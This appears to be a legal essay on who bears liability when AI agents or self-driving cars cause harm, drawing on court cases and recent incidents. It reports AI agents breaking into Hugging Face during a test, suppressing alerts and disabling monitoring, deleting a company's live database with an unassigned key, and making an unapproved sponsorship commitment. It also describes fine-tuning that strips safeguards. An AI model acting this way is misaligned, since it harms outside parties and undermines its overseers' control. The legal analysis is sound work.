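Courts judge a company by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after a hospital gave them a spinal anaesthetic in 1947. Disinfectant had apparently seeped into the glass containers through cracks too small to see. Nobody had known this could happen, so the hospital was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that stored its anaesthetic the same way after learning of the danger could not have defended itself on this ground.

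The Hugging Face attack will probably have a similar effect on AI developers. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. These reports appeared too late to show what OpenAI should have expected in July. They will be much more useful as evidence against a developer whose agents escape from a test in 2027.

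OpenAI's later findings will count against it in the same way. According to Boone, Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and found a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. If a future attack succeeds because an agent switched off its monitor, OpenAI will struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

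Knowledge from past incidents and tests covers only the kinds of harm they revealed. A history of hacking would not necessarily make it foreseeable that an agent would blackmail an employee. A claimant must also identify a reasonable precaution.

Wider knowledge of the risk could even weaken some product liability claims in Europe and Britain, because a producer might argue that nobody in 2027 expects a coding agent to be completely reliable. That argument should fail against a pedestrian, who never agreed to the risk, but it is more persuasive against a business that had read about PocketOS and still gave its agent a key that could delete everything.

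## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A business that gives a coding agent a key that can delete everything has probably been careless. The agent's maker may also have been careless if it let the agent run irreversible commands without asking anyone, and the host may have been careless to issue such a powerful key. When several parties contributed to the same loss, a court has to decide which of them must pay and how much.

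### Design, control and instruction

One view is that developers should be responsible because they shape what an agent tends to do. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives the economic argument that users are often badly placed to spot a defect, and may be unable to change how the agent works even if they do. Developers can reply that they can't estimate the risk they are taking on because they don't know what each customer will do with the agent.

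That reply supports the different view that responsibility should follow day-to-day control. The deployer picks the agent, gives it credentials and decides who supervises it. American courts already recognise claims for negligent hiring and supervision of people, and Gabison and Xian apply both to software. A business could be liable for negligent selection if it chose an unsuitable agent, and for failing to supervise that agent if it then passed work to other agents.

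Responsibility could also fall on whoever gave the instruction. This works well for misuse, where someone ordered the harm, but much less well for an unintended goal, which nobody asked for. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job, and the driverless car's passenger only asked to go home.

Two recent American rulings suggest that a developer can be held responsible for its software even when someone else is using it. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes both. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Perplexity's AI shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 the court ordered a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because the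 agent had the shoppers' permission but not Amazon's. Both rulings came early in their cases, so neither decides who must pay damages.

### The safety driver in Uber's fatal test crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at a phone.

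Investigators also found serious problems with the car. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

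In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez was clearly at fault, since a driver who had been watching would probably have stopped. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that almost never needs help, which people do badly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In psychology experiments, people tend to hold the event closest to an outcome most responsible, although this tendency almost disappears if the person who acted later broke no rule and the person who acted earlier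 did. Vasquez had broken an obvious rule, which made it easy to overlook Uber's decisions.

The criminal case did not decide whether Uber was responsible in civil law. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on confidential terms, so no court decided how much of the loss it should bear.

### The jury's division of fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury divided the fault for a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

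In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the regional federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive award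 to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

The victims argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in support of Tesla, argues that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause other crashes.

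That is a reasonable argument against the braking feature, but it is weaker against the other two. General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. The brief is right that McGee could have crashed any car by driving this way, but McGee might not have reached for the phone without believing that the car would cope. Tesla had encouraged that belief. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged.

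A driver's carelessness does not automatically excuse a manufacturer whose product makes carelessness more likely. The result might have been very different if McGee, the driver, had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing.

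Neither car was pursuing an unintended goal, and both had a person at the wheel whom a jury could blame. The driverless car that runs late signals has no such person, and the person closest to an AI agent's actions may be a user who typed a request and then stopped watching.

### Sorting cases by how the person and the AI worked together

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes looking at how much of the plan the person made. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans and divides interactions into three types: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning has two forms, depending on whether the AI or the person carries out the plan.

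| Interaction | What happens | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | The producer, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning, AI acts | The person sets a goal and the AI chooses how to reach it | The user for methods they controlled or knowingly approved; otherwise the developer or deployer, if it failed to limit risky actions |
| Collaborative planning, person acts | The AI gives advice and the person follows it | The person, if they failed to check; the developer, if it hid how uncertain the advice was |
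| Autonomous drift | The AI replaces the goal with one nobody accepted | The developer, under strict product liability |

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Although the man never approved the sponsorship, Yao treats this as collaborative planning because it was a way of getting him to Davos. Under the law on independent contractors, someone who sets a goal and leaves the method to a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao would protect the user for the same reason.

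In one example of drift, a companion chatbot gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves, although nothing the user wanted leads to that behaviour. Yao compares it to an employee's "frolic", which frees the employer from vicarious liability. Here the user is not liable, but the developer is liable for designing an agent that could change its goal without checking with anyone.

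To classify a harmful step, a court would look for four things in the agent's log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The answer to the second question separates drift from collaborative planning. A "yes" to the fourth means the agent should have asked for confirmation, but does not decide the category. An incident can change category partway through. Yao describes a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs and blog about its work, so the incident began as collaborative planning and moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack.

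The contractor comparison offers a clear way to decide when a user should not pay, but it is less helpful for deciding who should. The victim of a human contractor can sue the contractor. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao turns to the developer or deployer, comparing that party to a business that equipped the contractor with dangerous tools. But a toolmaker is not normally liable just because a contractor misused a sound tool, so the victim would still have to prove a defect or a lack of care.

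The category of drift also excludes most reward hacking. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut usually does so to complete its task, so a chain connects the task to the harm. The driverless car runs red lights to get its passenger home sooner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked were trying to do well in OpenAI's test. A claimant could argue that learning about the scorer had become a new goal, but on Yao's definitions the break-in looks more like an unapproved method. Yao's strict rule would then not apply, even though nobody chose the aim these systems were pursuing.

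### Who controlled what at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion would also count as collaborative planning, because the agent was trying to clear an obstacle in its assigned work. The agent probably exceeded its permissions by using a key from an unrelated file, and nobody had confirmed the deletion, a high-risk act. PocketOS, as the user, had not chosen this method, but it was also the deployer, so a court would have to compare its conduct with that of three suppliers.

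Anthropic influenced how the model reacts to obstacles by training it, but did not choose the task, the keys or the commands the agent could run without approval. Cursor had much more control over those commands. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging a live system. Crane also says a Cursor employee had acknowledged a "critical bug" in another protective feature four months earlier. Advertising protection makes it more reasonable for customers to rely on it, as with Tesla's video.

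PocketOS kept the key in a file the agent could read. It had created the key to manage web addresses, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that the same key could delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower keys but admits the company's process made the broadest one the easiest to create. A narrower key might not have helped much, because although Railway's standard keys could be limited to one project, a key for managing a live service's web address would still need access to that service's project. Unless Railway also limited what the key could do there, the agent could still have deleted the data.

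Railway also controlled how its system handled the deletion command. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those deletions. In an American federal court, PocketOS could not use that change to prove that Railway had been careless. It could use the change to show that a delay was feasible if Railway denied this, but the delay already on the website would probably be enough.

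On these facts, Railway and Cursor should probably bear the largest shares, since each could have prevented the loss with one simple check that did not depend on the model's judgement. PocketOS should bear some of it for relying on backups stored in the same volume, because Railway had warned in its documentation that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. The claim against Anthropic is the weakest, unless its records show that this model was unusually likely to delete data.

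### When one party cannot pay

Dividing fault by percentage doesn't guarantee that the victim receives the money. Suppose an AI agent causes an outsider a $10 million loss, and a court finds the developer 30% at fault, the deployer 50% and the user 20%. The deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | Developer pays | User pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
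| The developer is liable for the whole loss and then recovers the user's share | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| The solvent parties divide the deployer's share in proportion to their fault | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |

Under the second rule, called joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the developer. The developer may then claim contributions from the others, but its $5 million claim against the deployer is worthless. If the user is an ordinary person who can't pay $2 million, the developer bears almost the entire loss. If each party paid only its own share, the victim would get $3 million from the developer and little else.

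English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole of a loss that cannot be divided. The European Union's new product liability directive does the same when several companies are liable for the same damage. Some American states apply joint and several liability only to defendants who were more than half at fault, so the developer in this example would pay just $3 million there. Florida limits most defendants to their own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation rather than $129 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

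There is good reason to prefer joint and several liability for commercial agents, at least when the developer's fault was substantial. If a deployer goes bankrupt, somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim usually had no way to avoid it. A developer that sells access to its agent can require customers to carry insurance, or charge more to those that don't. The rule may still seem unfair when a developer that was 30% at fault has to pay 80% of the damages, and it gives victims a reason to add the richest company to every lawsuit, however small its part.

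The British rule for self-driving vehicles similarly avoids arguments over percentages. It excuses the named company from the regulator's notices only if the operator wholly caused the infraction. But the rule concerns enforcement by a regulator and does not make the company pay an injured person's whole loss.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

Businesses often divide these losses by contract. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who turns on automatic code execution accepts all the risks, including data loss. The terms also exclude lost profits and limit Cursor's total liability to the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Larger customers may have a separate agreement with different terms.

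Suppose a small company loses $150,000 when its coding agent deletes a database, and a court finds the agent's maker 35% at fault. The maker's share would be $52,500. But if the company paid $400 a month under terms like Cursor's, the maker's liability would be capped at $2,400, so the contract would matter far more than the court's division of fault.

Suppliers further up the chain protect themselves in similar ways. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, summarises Anthropic's business terms as limiting liability to 12 months of fees and excluding liability for lost data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also disclaim responsibility for other companies' features that a customer chooses to use through its services. If Cursor bought its model on these terms and had to compensate a customer, it could recover only a limited amount from Anthropic. But 12 months of fees from a company of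 Cursor's size would be a large sum, unlike the very small amount a small firm pays in six months.

A business cannot use a contract to avoid all liability. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. Yao would go further for AI agents. A user's informed and specific choice to let an agent act alone could increase the user's share of fault, but a general setting would not excuse the developer if the agent then took serious legal risks without asking. On that view, PocketOS should not be responsible for every deletion just because it enabled automatic execution with one click.

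Contracts between businesses also do not bind outsiders. The pedestrian hit by the driverless car never agreed to the developer's terms, so the developer cannot use them to limit the pedestrian's claim. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz makes the same point about agreements between AI vendors and deployers, which "do not bind consumers or regulators". PocketOS's rental customers would not be bound by Cursor's limit either, although they would still face the usual difficulty of suing over purely financial losses.

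A contract can still change who pays in the end. In the $10 million example, the deployer might have signed an indemnity, a promise to repay the developer for any claims the agent caused. A solvent deployer would bear the developer's $3 million as well as its own $5 million, or 80% of the loss, although it was only 50% at fault. The user would still owe the other $2 million. But the victim could still collect from the developer first, and the indemnity would be worth very little if the deployer became insolvent. Gabison and Xian expect developers and users to divide liability by contract, but argue that courts and legislators must first clarify who is liable without one, because otherwise neither side knows what it is giving up.

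### Modified models and public weights

A developer that keeps control of its model can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer. It loses most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. If the developer later discovers that the model behaves dangerously, it cannot recall the copies.

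Publication therefore moves day-to-day control to the deployer but leaves the original design with the developer. A deployer that trains the model further also takes over part of the design, and may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They found that even training on harmless data could weaken safeguards somewhat. A deployer that retrains a model for customer service should therefore test its safety again, even if none of the changes seemed related to safety.

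Older cases about machinery offer some guidance on whether the original developer remains liable after someone else modifies the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed it for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that a manufacturer might have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

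A developer that publishes a model's weights would rely on *Robinson*, because someone else changed the product. *Lopez* seems closer, because people publish weights partly so that others can modify them. The comparison is imperfect, because removing a forklift's guard only makes it more dangerous, while most modifications to a model make it more useful. A court might reasonably hold the developer responsible for failing to test the effects of easy and obvious changes, but not for an elaborate modification that nobody expected.

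The European product liability directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, including AI models. If a business builds such a model into a product it sells, the business is liable for the model's defects and the original developer is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that publishes a model to attract customers for its other services.

California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy also covers a deployer that modified the model, but the deployer could still blame the original developer. Public weights make that dispute easier to settle, because either side's experts can run the original model. Suppose they run each version on the same task 1,000 times, and the original deletes a database 40 times while the modified version does so 400 times. The modification then accounts for 360 of the 400 deletions, or 90%. A court would have good grounds to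 hold the deployer mostly responsible, but the developer would still have to explain the other 40 deletions.

Joint and several liability is harder to justify for published models. A developer that gives its model away has no list of customers, cannot require them to buy insurance and receives no fees from which to pay claims. But it chose to release the model in a way it could not reverse. If the deployer is anonymous and has no money, the victim of a careless release may have nobody to sue except the developer.

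## Whether rules made for cars can govern general AI agents

A government could name a company to be responsible for each AI agent before the agent starts work, as Britain does for self-driving vehicles. After an incident, a regulator would know whom to approach and could order a fix without first proving a defect or a lack of care. But the British scheme relies on facts about cars and roads that are often untrue of software.

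### The case for copying the vehicle scheme

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European policy institute Interface, applies the British approach to AI agents in some detail. Interface argues that liability should follow control, so if the law does not blame a person for how a car steers when it drives itself, it should not put most of the blame on a person who cannot control how an agent does a job.

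Interface sorts agents into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user stays mostly liable. At level 5, an agent decides and acts with very little human involvement, and more of the liability falls on the developer, which here includes everyone who built the model or the software around it. Interface expects this to affect design, because a developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that needs approval before it spends money. For robots and other physical AI systems, *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends defining a role like that of the authorised self-driving entity.

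The general argument is sound, but the Act works differently. It uses a single self-driving test, which a vehicle passes or fails, instead of a scale of levels. If a car that has passed breaks a traffic rule, the company faces notices and penalties from a regulator rather than prosecution for the driving.

A single threshold is also easier to apply than five levels, and Interface accepts that measuring an agent's autonomy is an unsolved research problem. An agent's level depends partly on the settings the customer chooses, not just on what the developer sold. Cursor's agent, for example, is much more autonomous when the customer lets it run commands automatically than when it asks for approval each time.

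### Fitting the three roles to an agent

| Role in the vehicle scheme | Closest match for an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The developer | Several companies may have built the agent |
| No-user-in-charge operator | The deployer | Most deployers are ordinary businesses |
| User-in-charge | The person supervising the task | That person also writes the instructions |

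In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would be the authorised entity. In the PocketOS case, a regulator would have to choose between Anthropic, which trained the model, and Cursor, which built the agent around it. Cursor is the better choice because it sold the finished product and decided which commands could run without approval. Cursor could not retrain the model, but car makers also depend on suppliers.

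Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why making one named party responsible may be unfair. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Users know the task but may never hear about failures a supplier has already seen, often because the supplier keeps them confidential. Reed and colleagues would leave the regulated user primarily responsible and give the other companies duties that match their knowledge and control. That is fairer, but it brings back the disputes over how to divide responsibility that the vehicle scheme was designed to avoid.

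Authorising a whole type of agent would also be difficult. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the regulator must describe a type of vehicle so that its assessment applies equally to every vehicle of that type. Cars from the same production line usually meet this condition, but copies of a coding agent may not, because customers choose the model and connect their own tools. A choice of four models and ten optional tools gives 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 combinations, not counting differences in the instructions and credentials that customers supply.

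The operator's role suits a ride company with a fleet and a control room. PocketOS was a small business using a programming tool, and no regulator could vet every business like it. The Act lets one company be both entity and operator, so Cursor could monitor agents on its customers' behalf. Cursor would then need access to much of their code and data, which many customers would refuse.

A programmer who watches an agent and can stop it is much like a user-in-charge, who must be in a position to take control. The man whose agent bought him a sponsorship in Davos while he slept was more like a passenger, because he was in no position to intervene. Under the vehicle rules, a licensed operator would have had to oversee the agent.

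Immunity for a person supervising an AI agent would need wider exceptions than immunity for a car user. Someone in a self-driving car picks a destination and has little influence over the driving, while an agent's user can ask for a harmful method or make one more likely. The immunity could cover harm from methods the agent chose, but not harm that the user requested, approved or made more likely by switching off a safeguard.

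Interface also warns of moral hazard. People might give risky jobs to the most autonomous agents because they expect to escape blame, so Interface would keep their duty to choose and oversee an agent carefully. British users of self-driving cars will be able to rely on the regulator's approval, but AI agents have no comparable approval.

### What a car has and a general agent lacks

A self-driving car has one task, so an examiner who watches it handle a few hundred junctions learns something useful about how it will handle the next one. A general agent may reconcile accounts and then rewrite a website, and success at the first task is little evidence that it will succeed at the second. Reed and colleagues also contrast vehicle rules, which are specific to one activity, with agents, which are a general-purpose technology.

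They also distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the user has, from "solution autonomy", the agent's freedom to choose the means. That would simplify regulation, since the regulator could concentrate on means. But the distinction is less clear for unintended goals. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the data they were supposed to find, and kept going because of a false belief about the scorer. Someone could reasonably call this either a strange means to the assigned goal or a new goal.

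A car also drives in a defined area. The regulator can authorise it for motorways in dry weather, and the car cannot discover a way to drive somewhere else. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, was working on a test copy until it found, in an unrelated file, a key that gave it access to the live database.

Traffic law and the Highway Code set out how a car should behave. The equivalent for an agent would be most of the law, including contracts, data protection and the rules of whatever profession it is assisting. An agent can also act in several countries at once, while a car is only ever in one. An agent started by someone in London may use a server in Frankfurt to change a record in Virginia, and the laws of the three places may differ on whether that was allowed.

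The last missing condition is a human standard. Britain compares a car with a careful and competent driver, and examiners have decades of experience recognising one. An agent that deletes data might be compared with a careful system administrator, but even a good comparison can mislead because agents work so fast. Suppose an administrator makes one destructive mistake in every 100,000 commands and types 100 commands a day. That works out to one mistake every 1,000 working days, or about four years. An agent with the same error rate that issues 20,000 commands a day will make one every five days. The standard would therefore have to limit the total harm as well as the error rate per command.

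### Authorising one kind of work at a time

Regulators could restore some of these conditions by authorising narrower uses. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests compulsory tests before release and limits that vary by field of work, somewhat as speed limits vary by road.

Payments are a good candidate for rules like those made for cars. A regulator could authorise an agent to pay invoices of up to £500 from one account to suppliers already approved by a person. The task and the area are clear, payment firms already have rules to follow, and the regulator can compare the agent's error rate with that of human clerks. The regulator would also need to cap the daily total, because otherwise an agent could split a £50,000 invoice into 100 payments of £500.

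System administration is harder to confine. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes that developers or deployers submit a list of the actions an agent may take alone, with a limit on how many it may take in a row. A limit would not have protected PocketOS, because a single command deleted the database. The list would have helped more, if something outside the agent had enforced it. The paper also suggests that an agent could track its own actions and stop at the limit, but the PocketOS agent broke the written rules it already had. An administrator's agent that can write and run its own scripts can do almost anything its keys allow, so a regulator would have to examine the keys as well as the list.

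Narrow authorisation could also push companies towards general products. Kolt argues that an agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard there than a general one. He recognises, however, that this might leave specialised agents to companies with fewer resources, which would make the agents less reliable. A developer could avoid the extra scrutiny by selling a general agent that can also make payments.

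The Act offers a way around this, because it authorises particular features of a vehicle. A car could have one feature for motorways and another for parking, and the authorisation must make it possible to tell which is on. Legislators could similarly require any agent that moves money to use an authorised payment feature, whatever its maker calls it. Banks could then refuse instructions from any other source.

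Even in finance, finding the responsible person may be difficult. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already makes senior managers personally answerable for parts of a firm's business. Yet its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which Reed and colleagues quote, warns that the regulator may not always be able to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decisions.

### Taking over from something faster than a reader

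The Act requires the regulator to set requirements so that, when a self-driving car signals its user to take over, the user can notice the signal and has enough time to prepare to drive. The car must keep driving safely until the user takes over, and it must also deal safely with the situation if nobody responds.

People cannot keep up with a fast agent in the same way. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish report in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,000 actions in under two days. If a supervisor needed 30 seconds to read and understand each action, reviewing them all would take about 142 hours, or nearly 18 working days. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that the more autonomously an agent operates, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so it should have only the powers it can use reliably alone.

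In one respect, though, an agent can hand control to a person more easily than a car can, because most software can pause safely while it waits, unlike a car on a motorway. An agent that needs permission to delete something can wait over a weekend for an answer. Some jobs are exceptions, such as a half-finished transfer between two databases, and for those the developer would have to design a safe stopping point.

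The harder problem is deciding when the agent must ask a human for help. A car asks the driver to take over when it recognises that it cannot cope. The PocketOS agent treated deletion as a sensible repair, so it had no reason to ask. A control outside the model should therefore request human intervention for certain types of action, such as permanent deletion or the use of a key that nobody assigned to the task.

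The person also needs to understand what they are taking over. A driver can look at the road, but a programmer may return to four hours of changes across dozens of files. The agent could write a summary, but Reed and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible and false, so an independent record of its commands would be safer. Porcaro notes that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the breach, so nobody there was in a position to take over.

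### Offences that depend on intent

The Act judges a car's conduct as if a person had been driving, but leaves out that person's state of mind. This works for speeding and would work for some things agents might do. In England, a company can be guilty of polluting a river without meaning to, so an agent that polluted a river by opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant would commit an infraction under the same test.

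The rule fails for crimes that require intent. In English law, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. If nobody can prove anything about the imaginary person's mind, an agent that invents a story to empty a pensioner's account has committed no infraction.

Financial markets provide a clearer example. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical small firm whose AI agent trades when its human traders are unavailable. Traders in American futures markets routinely and lawfully cancel orders, but placing an order intending to cancel it is a crime called spoofing. Suppose the agent learned that large orders move prices even if it cancels them a second later. Under the vehicle rule, its orders would be indistinguishable from lawful ones.

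#### The gap in American hacking law

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, points out that a rogue agent might break into a computer system in a way that would be a crime if a person did it knowingly, but that the agent may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a guilty state of mind in each of the provisions most likely to apply.

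| Provision | What it covers | What the defendant must have intended |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information | Unauthorised access |
| Section 1030(a)(4) | Access that furthers a fraud | To defraud |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending harmful code | Damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access that recklessly causes damage | Unauthorised access |

OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended the agents to access Hugging Face. The agents chose to do so, but a prosecutor cannot charge them because they are not people. A company can be guilty through its employees, but according to Mondaq, this depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and AI agents are not employees.

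Cohen and colleagues think a prosecution is still possible because running a powerful hacking agent with reduced safeguards and a route to the internet could count as reckless under section 1030(a)(5)(B). They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a student released a program that spread through university and military computers and caused much more damage than he expected. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim that a carmaker's remote software update had damaged a car's equipment.

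These cases are of limited help because the recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove intentional access. Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and Porsche chose to send its update to its customers' cars. But OpenAI chose to run a test that it meant to isolate. A prosecutor would have to argue that someone who takes a serious risk of a break-in intends the break-in, and courts usually distinguish recklessness from intent.

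Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through willful blindness, as Just Security explains. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that recklessness does not amount to willful blindness either. Managers who suspected that their agents had escaped and told staff not to check might meet the standard, but poor monitoring alone would not be enough.

The same gap affects victims who want compensation under the hacking law. Anyone who suffers loss "by reason of a violation" can sue, but without intent there is usually no violation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue on the basis of foreseeability, but this is doubtful because the statute expressly bars claims for the negligent design of software.

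A June 2026 executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions for misuse, but a president cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute.

Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that nobody may be liable for what a rogue agent does. The warning is therefore mostly right about hacking law, but it is too broad as a description of all law, because Hugging Face could still try to sue for negligence. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies legally responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

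Britain has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that Parliament may need to decide whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised.

#### Offences without intent

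*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers an agent that receives a lawful task and commits a crime to complete it, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know what they are helping with. Criminal law can convict someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime, but only if the person giving the orders has a guilty mind, which nobody has in this case.

Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and create strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. This would close the gap, but a criminal record is a severe penalty for a user who gave an agent a routine task, and "common knowledge" is hard to define when agents change every few months. The offences for developers are easier to defend, because a developer can test for the risk and a company would pay the fine. The Hawley-Murphy bill, which Graham describes, would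 also make developers and operators criminally liable, but only for hacking.

### Treating an agent's behaviour as evidence of intent

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would keep the requirement of intent but let courts use observable features of an AI system as a substitute for it. The system's "goal-directedness" would stand in for intent, its use of predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. To find the human decisions behind the system's behaviour, a court would then map the causal links between the system's acts and the choices of developers, deployers and users. The system would not become a legal person.

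In the Hugging Face case, the logs would show agents trying another route whenever one failed and using credentials that weren't theirs. That is good evidence that the access was not accidental. The map would then lead back to OpenAI's decisions to reduce the safeguards, reward success at hacking and rely on the isolation it had built.

Courts already infer intent from what a program does. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a trader used software to place large orders and cancel them almost immediately. On one exchange, more than a third of his small orders were filled, but fewer than one in 1,000 of his large ones were. An appeals court upheld his conviction for spoofing, partly because of this pattern.

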